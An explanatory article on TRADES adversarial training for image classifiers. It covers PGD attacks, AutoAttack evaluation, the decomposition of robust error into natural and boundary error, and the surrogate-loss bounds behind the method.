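# TRADES and the split of robust error into natural and boundary error

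## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

TRADES is a method for training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a way to trade accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy under attack. The method is based on the fact that a classifier's error under attack equals its error on unmodified images plus the share of all images that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to change the result.

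### From an image to class probabilities

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and computes one number, a logit $z_i$, for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie, so a tiny step can change the prediction. With two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough, since its sign gives the class and the boundary is where $f(x) = 0$.

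Training adjusts the network's weights so as to lower a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which for an image with true class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

It is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right class, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Cross-entropy needs a label. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does not, because it compares one probability distribution with another:

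$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog, and a slight change to the pixels shifts these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the prediction changes from cat to dog. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy for the label "cat" rises from 0.36 to 0.92. The KL divergence of the first set of probabilities from the second is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.1)$, or about 0.208; in the other direction it is about 0.234. Cross-entropy measures how well the probabilities match the label, whereas the KL term measures how much they change and doesn't use the label. A network that wrongly answered "dog" with the same probabilities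 before and after the change would therefore have a KL divergence of zero and a high cross-entropy.

Most experiments on TRADES use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many images. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is often a Wide ResNet. Residual networks add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, widened the layers instead of adding more, and their 16-layer network was more accurate than residual networks a thousand layers deep. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the widening factor.

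### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep networks with good test accuracy misclassify images that look the same as ones they classify correctly. They guessed that such images are extremely rare in natural data but lie close to virtually every test image, and said they did not understand how often they occur. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described these inputs in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as the product of small but intentionally worst-case perturbations, whereas random noise of the same size usually does little harm.

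Take an image $x$ that the classifier assigns to its correct class $c$, a distance $d$, and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which is the largest distance that counts as small. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if its pixel values are valid, $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$, and the classifier assigns $x'$ to a class other than $c$. Ideally $d$ would measure how different two images look to a person, but nobody has a good operational definition of that, so researchers use two simple norms instead.

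The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and attacks clip any value that would leave this range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, which makes the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 $8/255$, or roughly 0.031. This is eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. A CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

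The $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3072 values, this budget changes each by only about 2.3 steps, but an attacker may also use it all to move one value by half the full range. A perturbation that uses the whole $\ell_\infty$ budget on every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. The two budgets therefore describe rather different attackers, and a robustness figure means little unless the norm and budget are reported with it.

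### Projected gradient descent

An attacker with full access to the network can find an adversarial example by holding the weights fixed and changing the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

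Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. For the $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: move any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted one, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
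5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss; it descends the negative of it.)

### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the core of a training method. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

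$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, each step of standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their true labels.

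Theory does not guarantee a solution to either half of the problem, because the loss is neither concave in the image nor convex in the weights. The evidence for the method was largely experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the many local maxima it reached had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better than PGD. They justified the outer step with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. But the theorem assumes a smoother function than these networks compute and an exact maximum, which PGD does not provide. The loss on adversarial examples nevertheless fell steadily during training.

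The strength of the training attack and the size of the network both mattered. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget overfitted to that one narrow kind of perturbation and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes collapsed into predicting the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10 the team therefore used a residual network with layers ten times wider than usual, and trained it against a PGD attack of seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale). This architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

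### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

With the same perturbation budget each time, that network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% against PGD with twenty steps.

Robust accuracy, properly defined, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. What researchers do is run an attack and count the images that survive, and since a better attack might have broken some of the survivors, the count is an upper bound on the true figure. A weak attack gives a flattering one. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, which are often far too low.)

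The gap can be very large under gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of masking, for instance by inserting operations with no usable derivative or by randomizing the input. With attacks designed to get around these obstacles, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Standard adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

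Masking can occur without the designer intending it. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a sum of terms whose coefficients are $p_y - 1$ and the probabilities of the wrong classes. If the network is so confident that $p_y$ rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, every coefficient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network in roughly this condition, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. In their most extreme case, a network that kept 89.48% accuracy under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy fell to 0.00% under other attacks.

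### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, resuming from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's by another gap between logits, so rescaling the logits cannot flatten it. The attack tries nine rival classes in turn.
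- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, where the two PGD variants look for any successful one within the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network, and so gradient masking gives no protection from it.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

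AutoAttack became the standard attack for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to make results from different papers comparable. Each entry lists the model's clean accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, its architecture, where the paper appeared and whether training used extra data. The leaderboard also lists the robust accuracy under another attack if that figure is lower. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and $4/255$ on ImageNet, and the $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

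The maintainers accept only models that AutoAttack can measure fairly. A model must have generally nonzero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude some defences that might be sound, a bias that Croce and colleagues acknowledge and accept to get reliable numbers. They also flag any entry on which Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, since an attack that does not use gradients should rarely succeed where the others failed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four main tracks: 98 for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$, 20 for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

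### What standard adversarial training left open

By 2018, standard adversarial training had survived attacks that broke most other defences, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. Its objective offered no explicit way to adjust this trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The clean image enters the min-max formula only as the centre of the region that the attack searches, and no separate term rewards classifying it correctly. The only quantity left to adjust is $\epsilon$, which sets the attacker's strength. Reducing it to regain clean accuracy means training against a weaker attacker than the model is expected to face.

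Zhang and colleagues considered this one of the most important open questions in the field. They proposed TRADES ("TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"), which keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a weighted penalty for how much an attack changes the model's output. Their entry to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, based on the same approach, had already taken first place among roughly 2,000 submissions. The TRADES loss has two terms because robust error can be split into two parts, natural error and boundary error.

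## Robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error

With two classes, the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$, and the classifier gets an input right when its score $f(x)$ has the same sign as $y$, that is, when $f(x)y > 0$. Write $\mathbb{B}(x, \epsilon)$ for the set of all inputs within the budget $\epsilon$ of $x$, including $x$ itself. For a random labelled example $(X, Y)$, the three errors are

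$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr\left[f(X)Y \le 0\right]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\left[\exists X' \in \mathbb{B}(X, \epsilon):\ f(X')Y \le 0\right]$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr\left[f(X)Y > 0 \ \text{and}\ \exists X' \in \mathbb{B}(X, \epsilon):\ f(X')f(X) \le 0\right]$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs for which the classifier gets at least one permitted version wrong. Boundary error, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but for which a permitted change would flip the sign of its score. A score of exactly zero counts as an error for either label.

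### The proof

The identity $R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$ holds for each labelled example separately. If the classifier gets $x$ wrong, the example adds to natural error, and it also adds to robust error because the attacker can leave $x$ unchanged. It can't add to boundary error, which requires a correct prediction on $x$.

Now suppose the classifier gets $x$ right, so $f(x)$ and $y$ have the same sign and the example adds nothing to natural error. For any $x'$ within the budget, $f(x')y \le 0$ holds exactly when $f(x')f(x) \le 0$, so the example adds to robust error exactly when it adds to boundary error. Whether the classifier gets $x$ right or wrong, the example's contribution to robust error is therefore the sum of its contributions to natural error and boundary error. Averaging over all examples gives the identity.

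The argument holds for any network, norm or data, and for a finite test set as well as a probability distribution. It is exact, and approximations enter only when smooth losses replace the counts.

For more than two classes, let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the predicted class. Natural error is then the probability that $\hat{y}(X) \ne Y$, and robust error is the probability that $\hat{y}(X') \ne Y$ for some permitted $X'$. Boundary error is the probability that $\hat{y}(X) = Y$ while $\hat{y}(X') \ne \hat{y}(X)$ for some permitted $X'$. The identity follows from the same two cases, because on a correctly classified input, differing from the label is the same as differing from the original prediction. With many classes, an attack may also change one wrong prediction to another, such as from "dog" to "frog" on a photograph of a cat. This doesn't add to the robust error, because the photograph already counts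 as a natural error.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, wrote the many-class boundary error as a product:

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = (1 - R_{\text{nat}}) \cdot s$$

where $s$ is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attacker can break. Boundary error can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. It can also fall for an unwelcome reason, namely that the classifier gets fewer inputs right to begin with.

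### Ten points on a line

Take ten labelled points on a line, a classifier that predicts "+" above 5 and "−" below, and a budget of 1.

| Position | True label | Prediction | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | no error |
| 2 | − | − | no error |
| 3 | + | − | natural error |
| 4.2 | − | − | boundary error |
| 4.6 | − | − | boundary error |
| 5.3 | − | + | natural error |
| 5.7 | + | + | boundary error |
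| 7 | + | + | no error |
| 8 | + | + | no error |
| 9 | + | + | no error |

The classifier gets two of the ten points wrong without any attack, so natural error is 0.2. It gets three more right, but they lie within 1 of the threshold, so boundary error is 0.3. Counted directly, robust error is 0.5, because an attacker can get a wrong answer at five of the ten points (3, 4.2, 4.6, 5.3 and 5.7).

Changing the budget affects only the boundary term. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can break only the point at 4.6, and robust error falls to 0.3. At a budget of 5, the attacker can break all eight correctly classified points, so boundary error reaches its maximum of 0.8 and robust error is 1.

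Moving the threshold changes both terms. At 5.5 the classifier makes one mistake and leaves three correct points exposed, while at 6.2 it makes two mistakes and leaves two exposed. Robust error is 0.4 in both cases, so the choice between these thresholds depends on how much accuracy on unmodified inputs matters.

A classifier that always answers "+" has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. Its natural error is 0.5 because half of the labels are "−", so its robust error is also 0.5. A training method that minimized only boundary error could therefore produce a classifier that gives the same answer for every input.

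The point at 5.3 is both misclassified and close to the threshold. It counts once, as a natural error. An attacker could move it to 4.9, where the classifier would get it right, but this does not reduce robust error, because a point counts as a robust error if any permitted version of it is misclassified.

### Lying near the boundary

Four of the ten points lie within 1 of the threshold, but boundary error is 0.3 because it excludes the misclassified point at 5.3. The probability of lying near the boundary includes both correctly classified and misclassified points, so it is always at least as large as the boundary error. With many classes, the corresponding quantity is the probability that some permitted change alters the prediction, which Tao and colleagues call the stability risk. They proved that it equals the boundary error plus the share of all inputs that are misclassified and have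 a prediction that a permitted change can alter. In the example this is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$.

On real images, many more inputs can lie near the decision boundary than the boundary error includes. Tao and colleagues studied an attacker who hides a bad model's flaws during testing by perturbing images so that the model classifies them correctly. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network trained with TRADES scored 81.05% on clean images, 53.32% under a harmful attack and 95.17% under a helpful one. Its boundary error was 27.73%. Another 14.12% of the images were misclassified but could be corrected by a small change, and these made up about three quarters of the network's mistakes. Together, the two groups put at least 41.85% of the test images near a decision boundary, about 1.5 times the boundary error.

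This gap matters for TRADES because its label-free penalty also acts on misclassified images near the boundary, where it may only make the wrong prediction more stable. Zhang and colleagues accepted the gap in their proof, which bounds the boundary error by the probability that an image lies near the boundary.

Later papers sometimes do not distinguish the two quantities. Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023) defined boundary error in *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* as the probability that some permitted change alters the prediction, without requiring the original prediction to be correct. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) describes it in similar words. The identity fails with that definition. In the ten-point example, the two terms would add up to 0.6, but the robust error is 0.5.

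### Rival definitions of adversarial risk

Behind this confusion is a disagreement about what makes an attack successful. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the prediction on the perturbed input $x'$:

- Under the **prediction-change** definition, the attack succeeds if the prediction on $x'$ differs from the prediction on $x$.
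- Under the **corrupted-instance** definition, it succeeds if the prediction on $x'$ differs from the true label of $x$.
- Under the **error-region** definition, it succeeds if the prediction on $x'$ differs from the true label of $x'$ itself.

TRADES uses the corrupted-instance definition of robust error. This agrees with the error-region definition if no permitted change alters the true label. If the classifier also labels every original input correctly, both agree with the prediction-change definition.

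The three definitions can give different values when a small change can alter the true label. Suppose the true label on a line switches at 5 and the classifier switches there too. Moving a point from 4.8 to 5.2 then changes the prediction, as it should. This perfect classifier has an error-region risk of zero, but the other two definitions count the point as an error. In Zhang and colleagues' toy example, the labels alternate along a line, and the perfect classifier has a boundary error of 1 because of this effect.

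The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues analysed rules over random bit strings. Each rule answers "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, and the attacker may flip a limited number of bits. Suppose the true rule requires two particular bits and the learned rule requires those two plus eighteen others. With three flips, their formulas give an error-region risk of 100%, a corrupted-instance risk of about 25% and a prediction-change risk of about 0.1%. The learned rule almost always answers "no", and three flips rarely change that. But the attacker can always set the two bits the true rule requires, which makes "no" the wrong answer. Nearly all of the 25% is natural error, so the boundary error is close to zero.

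Diochnos and colleagues concluded that the error-region definition should be the default. The choice of definition matters much less for photographs with a budget of $8/255$, because changes that small rarely make a cat look like a dog to a person. The corrupted-instance definition is also more practical because it needs only the original image's label, and benchmarks don't label perturbed images.

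In regression, where the model predicts a number and there is no decision boundary, the split holds only up to constant factors. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, measured risk as the squared difference between the prediction on a perturbed input and the true function at the original input. They compared it with a TRADES-style objective that adds the ordinary squared error and the largest squared change in the prediction, weighted equally. After they subtracted the noise in the data from the objective, the risk was between one fifth and twice the remainder.

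### Reading boundary error off published results

Accuracy is one minus error, so the identity rearranges to

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}$$

Readers can therefore calculate a model's boundary error from any paper that reports its clean and robust accuracy on the same test images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD for standard adversarial training. TRADES, with a penalty weight of 6, scored 84.92% and 56.61%.

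| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 12.70% | 40.26% | 52.96% |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

TRADES had 2.38 points more natural error than standard adversarial training but 11.95 points less boundary error, so its robust error was 9.57 points lower. Boundary error can fall simply because a model classifies fewer clean images correctly, which leaves fewer for the attack to break. The attack broke 46.1% of the images that standard adversarial training got right, but only 33.3% of those that TRADES got right. By the product formula, if the attack had broken 46.1% for TRADES too, its boundary error would have been about 39.2%, so its lower clean accuracy explains only about one point of the difference in boundary error.

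The attack has no influence on natural error, which comes from unmodified images. A weak attack therefore understates the boundary error alone. Zhang and colleagues tested two TRADES models, with penalty weights of 1 and 6, against several attacks. The natural errors stayed at 11.36% and 15.08% throughout, while the measured boundary errors varied widely:

| Attack | Boundary error, weight 1 | Boundary error, weight 6 |
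|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 4.23% | 3.34% |
| DeepFool | 29.54% | 23.54% |
| MI-FGSM (uses momentum) | 37.38% | 26.97% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 39.50% | 28.31% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 39.74% | 28.49% |

The model with weight 1 appears more robust under the L-BFGS attack, at 84.41% against 81.58%, but the order reverses under PGD. The L-BFGS attack finds so little of the boundary error that its ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy. A comparison based on a weak attack therefore tends to favour the model that lost less clean accuracy, which is a particular problem when judging a method designed to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

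### The split within each class

The identity also holds within each class, because the proof applies to each example separately. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* to study why adversarial training works much worse for some classes than others. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at $8/255$.

After ordinary training, the attack succeeded on every image in every class, so each class's boundary error equaled its clean accuracy, 88.7% for cats and 98.2% for cars. Standard adversarial training lowered boundary error for cars to 28.2% and raised their natural error by 4.3 points. For cats, it lowered boundary error only to 47.9% and raised natural error by 23.5 points, to 34.8%.

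Cats had the highest natural error and the highest robust error (82.7%), but deer had the largest boundary error (53.9%). The product formula explains why. The attack succeeded on 73% of the correctly classified cats and 68% of the correctly classified deer, but the network had classified more deer correctly.

To explain the disparity, Xu and colleagues analysed two bell-shaped clouds of points, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. For a linear classifier, minimizing robust error amounts to minimizing natural error after moving the clouds' centres towards each other by the budget. They proved that this shifts the decision boundary towards the harder class, raising its natural error and lowering the easier class's. Real networks fit this pattern only partly, since natural error rose for all ten classes in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

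Their remedy constrains the natural error and the boundary error of each class separately, so that neither may exceed the average by more than a few points. They avoided constraining robust error directly because it contains natural error, and extra weight on one would also put weight on the other. During training, the method measures both errors for each class on held-out images and increases the weight on whichever term is too high. The boundary term uses the KL penalty from TRADES. (Their printed formula for boundary error omits the condition that the prediction be correct, but their average natural and boundary errors add up to the robust error to within a point, so they evidently applied it.)

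Reweighting lowered the worst natural error of any class from 33.8% to 22.5%, but the worst boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight on boundary error for the deer class alone, its boundary error fell, but mainly in exchange for higher natural error. Training that class against a larger perturbation budget lowered its boundary error without raising its natural error. Combining both techniques for all classes reduced the worst boundary error to 44.5% and the worst robust error from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average natural error rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. TRADES with a weight of 6 had a lower average robust error than the combined method (49.3% against 52.7%) but a higher worst-class robust error (77.6% against 69.5%). These figures come from PGD attacks, so the true boundary errors may be higher.

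Some later methods kept the separate constraints. Zhou and colleagues added them to a training scheme that perturbs some images in the helpful direction, such as those that are probably mislabeled. Other methods work with robust error as a whole. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) starts from a table of the errors a classifier makes under attack, where each column adds up to one class's robust error, and aims to reduce the largest column total.

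The disparity between classes persists in later models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) computed a robustness score for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, trained with TRADES and other methods against $\ell_2$ perturbations. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the models, and models with higher overall scores tended to have wider gaps between classes. The score is based on how far the true class's probability exceeds that of the most likely other class, and a misclassified image scores zero. A low score for cats can therefore come from natural error, from correct predictions close to the boundary, or from both.

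## The upper bound that replaces the two errors with smooth losses

Training can't minimize natural error and boundary error directly. Both are counts, so a tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves them unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Minimizing such a count is also NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced each count with a surrogate loss and proved, for two classes, that the two surrogates together give an upper bound on the robust error.

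### Classification calibration and the psi-transform

A surrogate loss $\phi$ turns the product $f(x)y$ into a penalty. The product is positive when the classifier is right, so $\phi$ should be small for positive values and large for negative ones. The average penalty is $R_\phi(f) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(f(X)Y)]$, its lowest value over all score functions is $R_\phi^*$, and the lowest possible natural error is $R_{\text{nat}}^*$.

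Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006) when a low surrogate loss guarantees a low natural error. Their analysis starts from a single input whose label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$. A score of $\alpha$ at this input has the average penalty

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of this penalty over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, which means that a score with the wrong sign has a higher average penalty than the best score. A convex loss meets this condition exactly when it has a negative slope at zero.

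With the exponential loss $\phi(\alpha) = e^{-\alpha}$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the best score is about 1.10, which gives an expected loss of 0.6. Among scores of zero or below, zero has the lowest expected loss, which is 1. The wrong sign therefore adds at least 0.4 to the expected loss. It adds 0.8 to the error, because the classifier is then wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%.

The psi-transform relates these two costs for every $\eta$. If the wrong sign adds $\theta = 2\eta - 1$ to the error, the least it can add to the loss is

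$$\tilde\psi(\theta) = H^-\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

and $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds $\tilde\psi$. Convexity matters because it allows the relation to pass from single inputs to averages, by Jensen's inequality:

$$\psi\left(R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R_{\text{nat}}^*\right) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

The inverse $\psi^{-1}$ gives the largest excess error compatible with a given excess loss. Zhang and colleagues list the transform $\psi$ for four calibrated losses. The last column shows $\psi^{-1}$ for an excess loss of 0.02.

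| Loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max\{1-\alpha, 0\}$ | $\theta$ | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 0.02 |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 0.17 |

For the exponential loss, $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2} = 0.02$ gives $\theta \approx 0.199$, so a classifier whose loss is within 0.02 of the best possible might have an error rate almost 20 percentage points higher than the best classifier's. Near zero, this $\psi$ behaves like $\theta^2/2$, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 2 percentage points requires an excess loss of about 0.0002, a hundred times smaller.

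Cross-entropy, the loss TRADES uses in practice, has the same weakness. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that with any number of classes and a rich enough family of classifiers, the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$. They also showed that the square-root form can't be improved in general.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) improves the bound for data with little label noise. Its version is linear in the excess loss if no label is close to 50/50. With the exponential loss, if every label is at least 90% predictable, an excess loss of 0.02 limits the excess error to 0.05.

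### The upper bound and its proof

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers any calibrated, non-negative loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, any score function $f$, any distribution of data and any $\lambda > 0$:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{nat}}^* \le \psi^{-1}\left(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\left(\frac{f(X')f(X)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

The first term on the right measures how far the ordinary loss is from its optimum. The second penalizes inputs whose score an attacker can push towards or past zero, and it doesn't use the label. The proof takes five steps.

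1. **Split the robust error.** By the identity, the left side equals $\left(R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R_{\text{nat}}^*\right) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$. This step needs nothing from the loss.
2. **Bound the excess natural error** by $\psi^{-1}(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*)$. This step needs calibration, without which $\psi$ would have no usable inverse.
3. **Drop the condition "correctly classified".** The boundary error is at most the probability that an input lies near the decision boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it right. This step also needs nothing from the loss.
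4. **Rewrite that probability as an average.** An input lies near the boundary if $f(x')f(x)/\lambda \le 0$ for some permitted $x'$. Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ doesn't alter the sign, so this step is exact for every $\lambda$.
5. **Replace the count with the loss.** Each input near the boundary counts as 1 and every other input as 0. The loss is at least as large in both cases if $\phi(u) \ge 1$ for all $u \le 0$ and $\phi(u) \ge 0$ elsewhere.

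The fifth step needs slightly more than the theorem's condition that $\phi(0) \ge 1$, because a calibrated loss could meet that condition and still fall below 1 at some negative input. The step holds if $\phi$ also never increases, which is true of all four losses in the table. All four also equal exactly 1 at zero, but the logistic loss does so only with a base-2 logarithm. With the natural logarithm, $\phi(0)$ is about 0.69.

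Three of the steps can make the bound loose. The second has the square-root problem described above. The third adds every misclassified input near the boundary, and Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that there can be many of these. The effect of the fifth depends on $\lambda$, since a small $\lambda$ makes the bound tighter on safe inputs and looser on vulnerable ones. Suppose we use the hinge loss and an input has a score of 0.5. If an attacker can lower the score only to 0.4, the prediction is safe and the true contribution is 0, but the penalty is $\phi(0.2) = 0.8$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi(2) = 0$ with $\lambda = 0.1$. If the attacker can lower the score to $-0.4$, the true contribution is 1, and the penalty is 1.2 with $\lambda = 1$ and 3 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

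### The matching lower bound

Zhang and colleagues describe their bound as the tightest possible one "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". The support for this is their Theorem 3.2, which applies if $\phi(u)$ approaches zero as $u$ grows, as it does for all four losses. Write $P$ for the penalty term. For any target $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any tolerance $\xi > 0$, there is a distribution, a score function and a $\lambda$ for which $R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R_{\text{nat}}^* = \theta$ and

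$$\psi(\theta - P) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^* \le \psi(\theta - P) + \xi$$

The left inequality is Theorem 3.1 rearranged. The right one means that, for this example, the upper bound can be arbitrarily close to the true value.

The example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and "+" is the more likely label at both. The score function is negative at both, so it predicts the less likely label. Zhang and colleagues choose its values so that the surrogate loss is close to the lowest possible for scores with the wrong sign. They choose the probabilities of the two inputs and of their labels so that the excess errors average to $\theta$ and the excess losses to nearly $\psi(\theta)$. Two inputs are necessary only where $\tilde\psi$ is not convex, because a weighted average of two of its values can then reach the lower curve $\psi$. For the four losses in the table, one input is enough.

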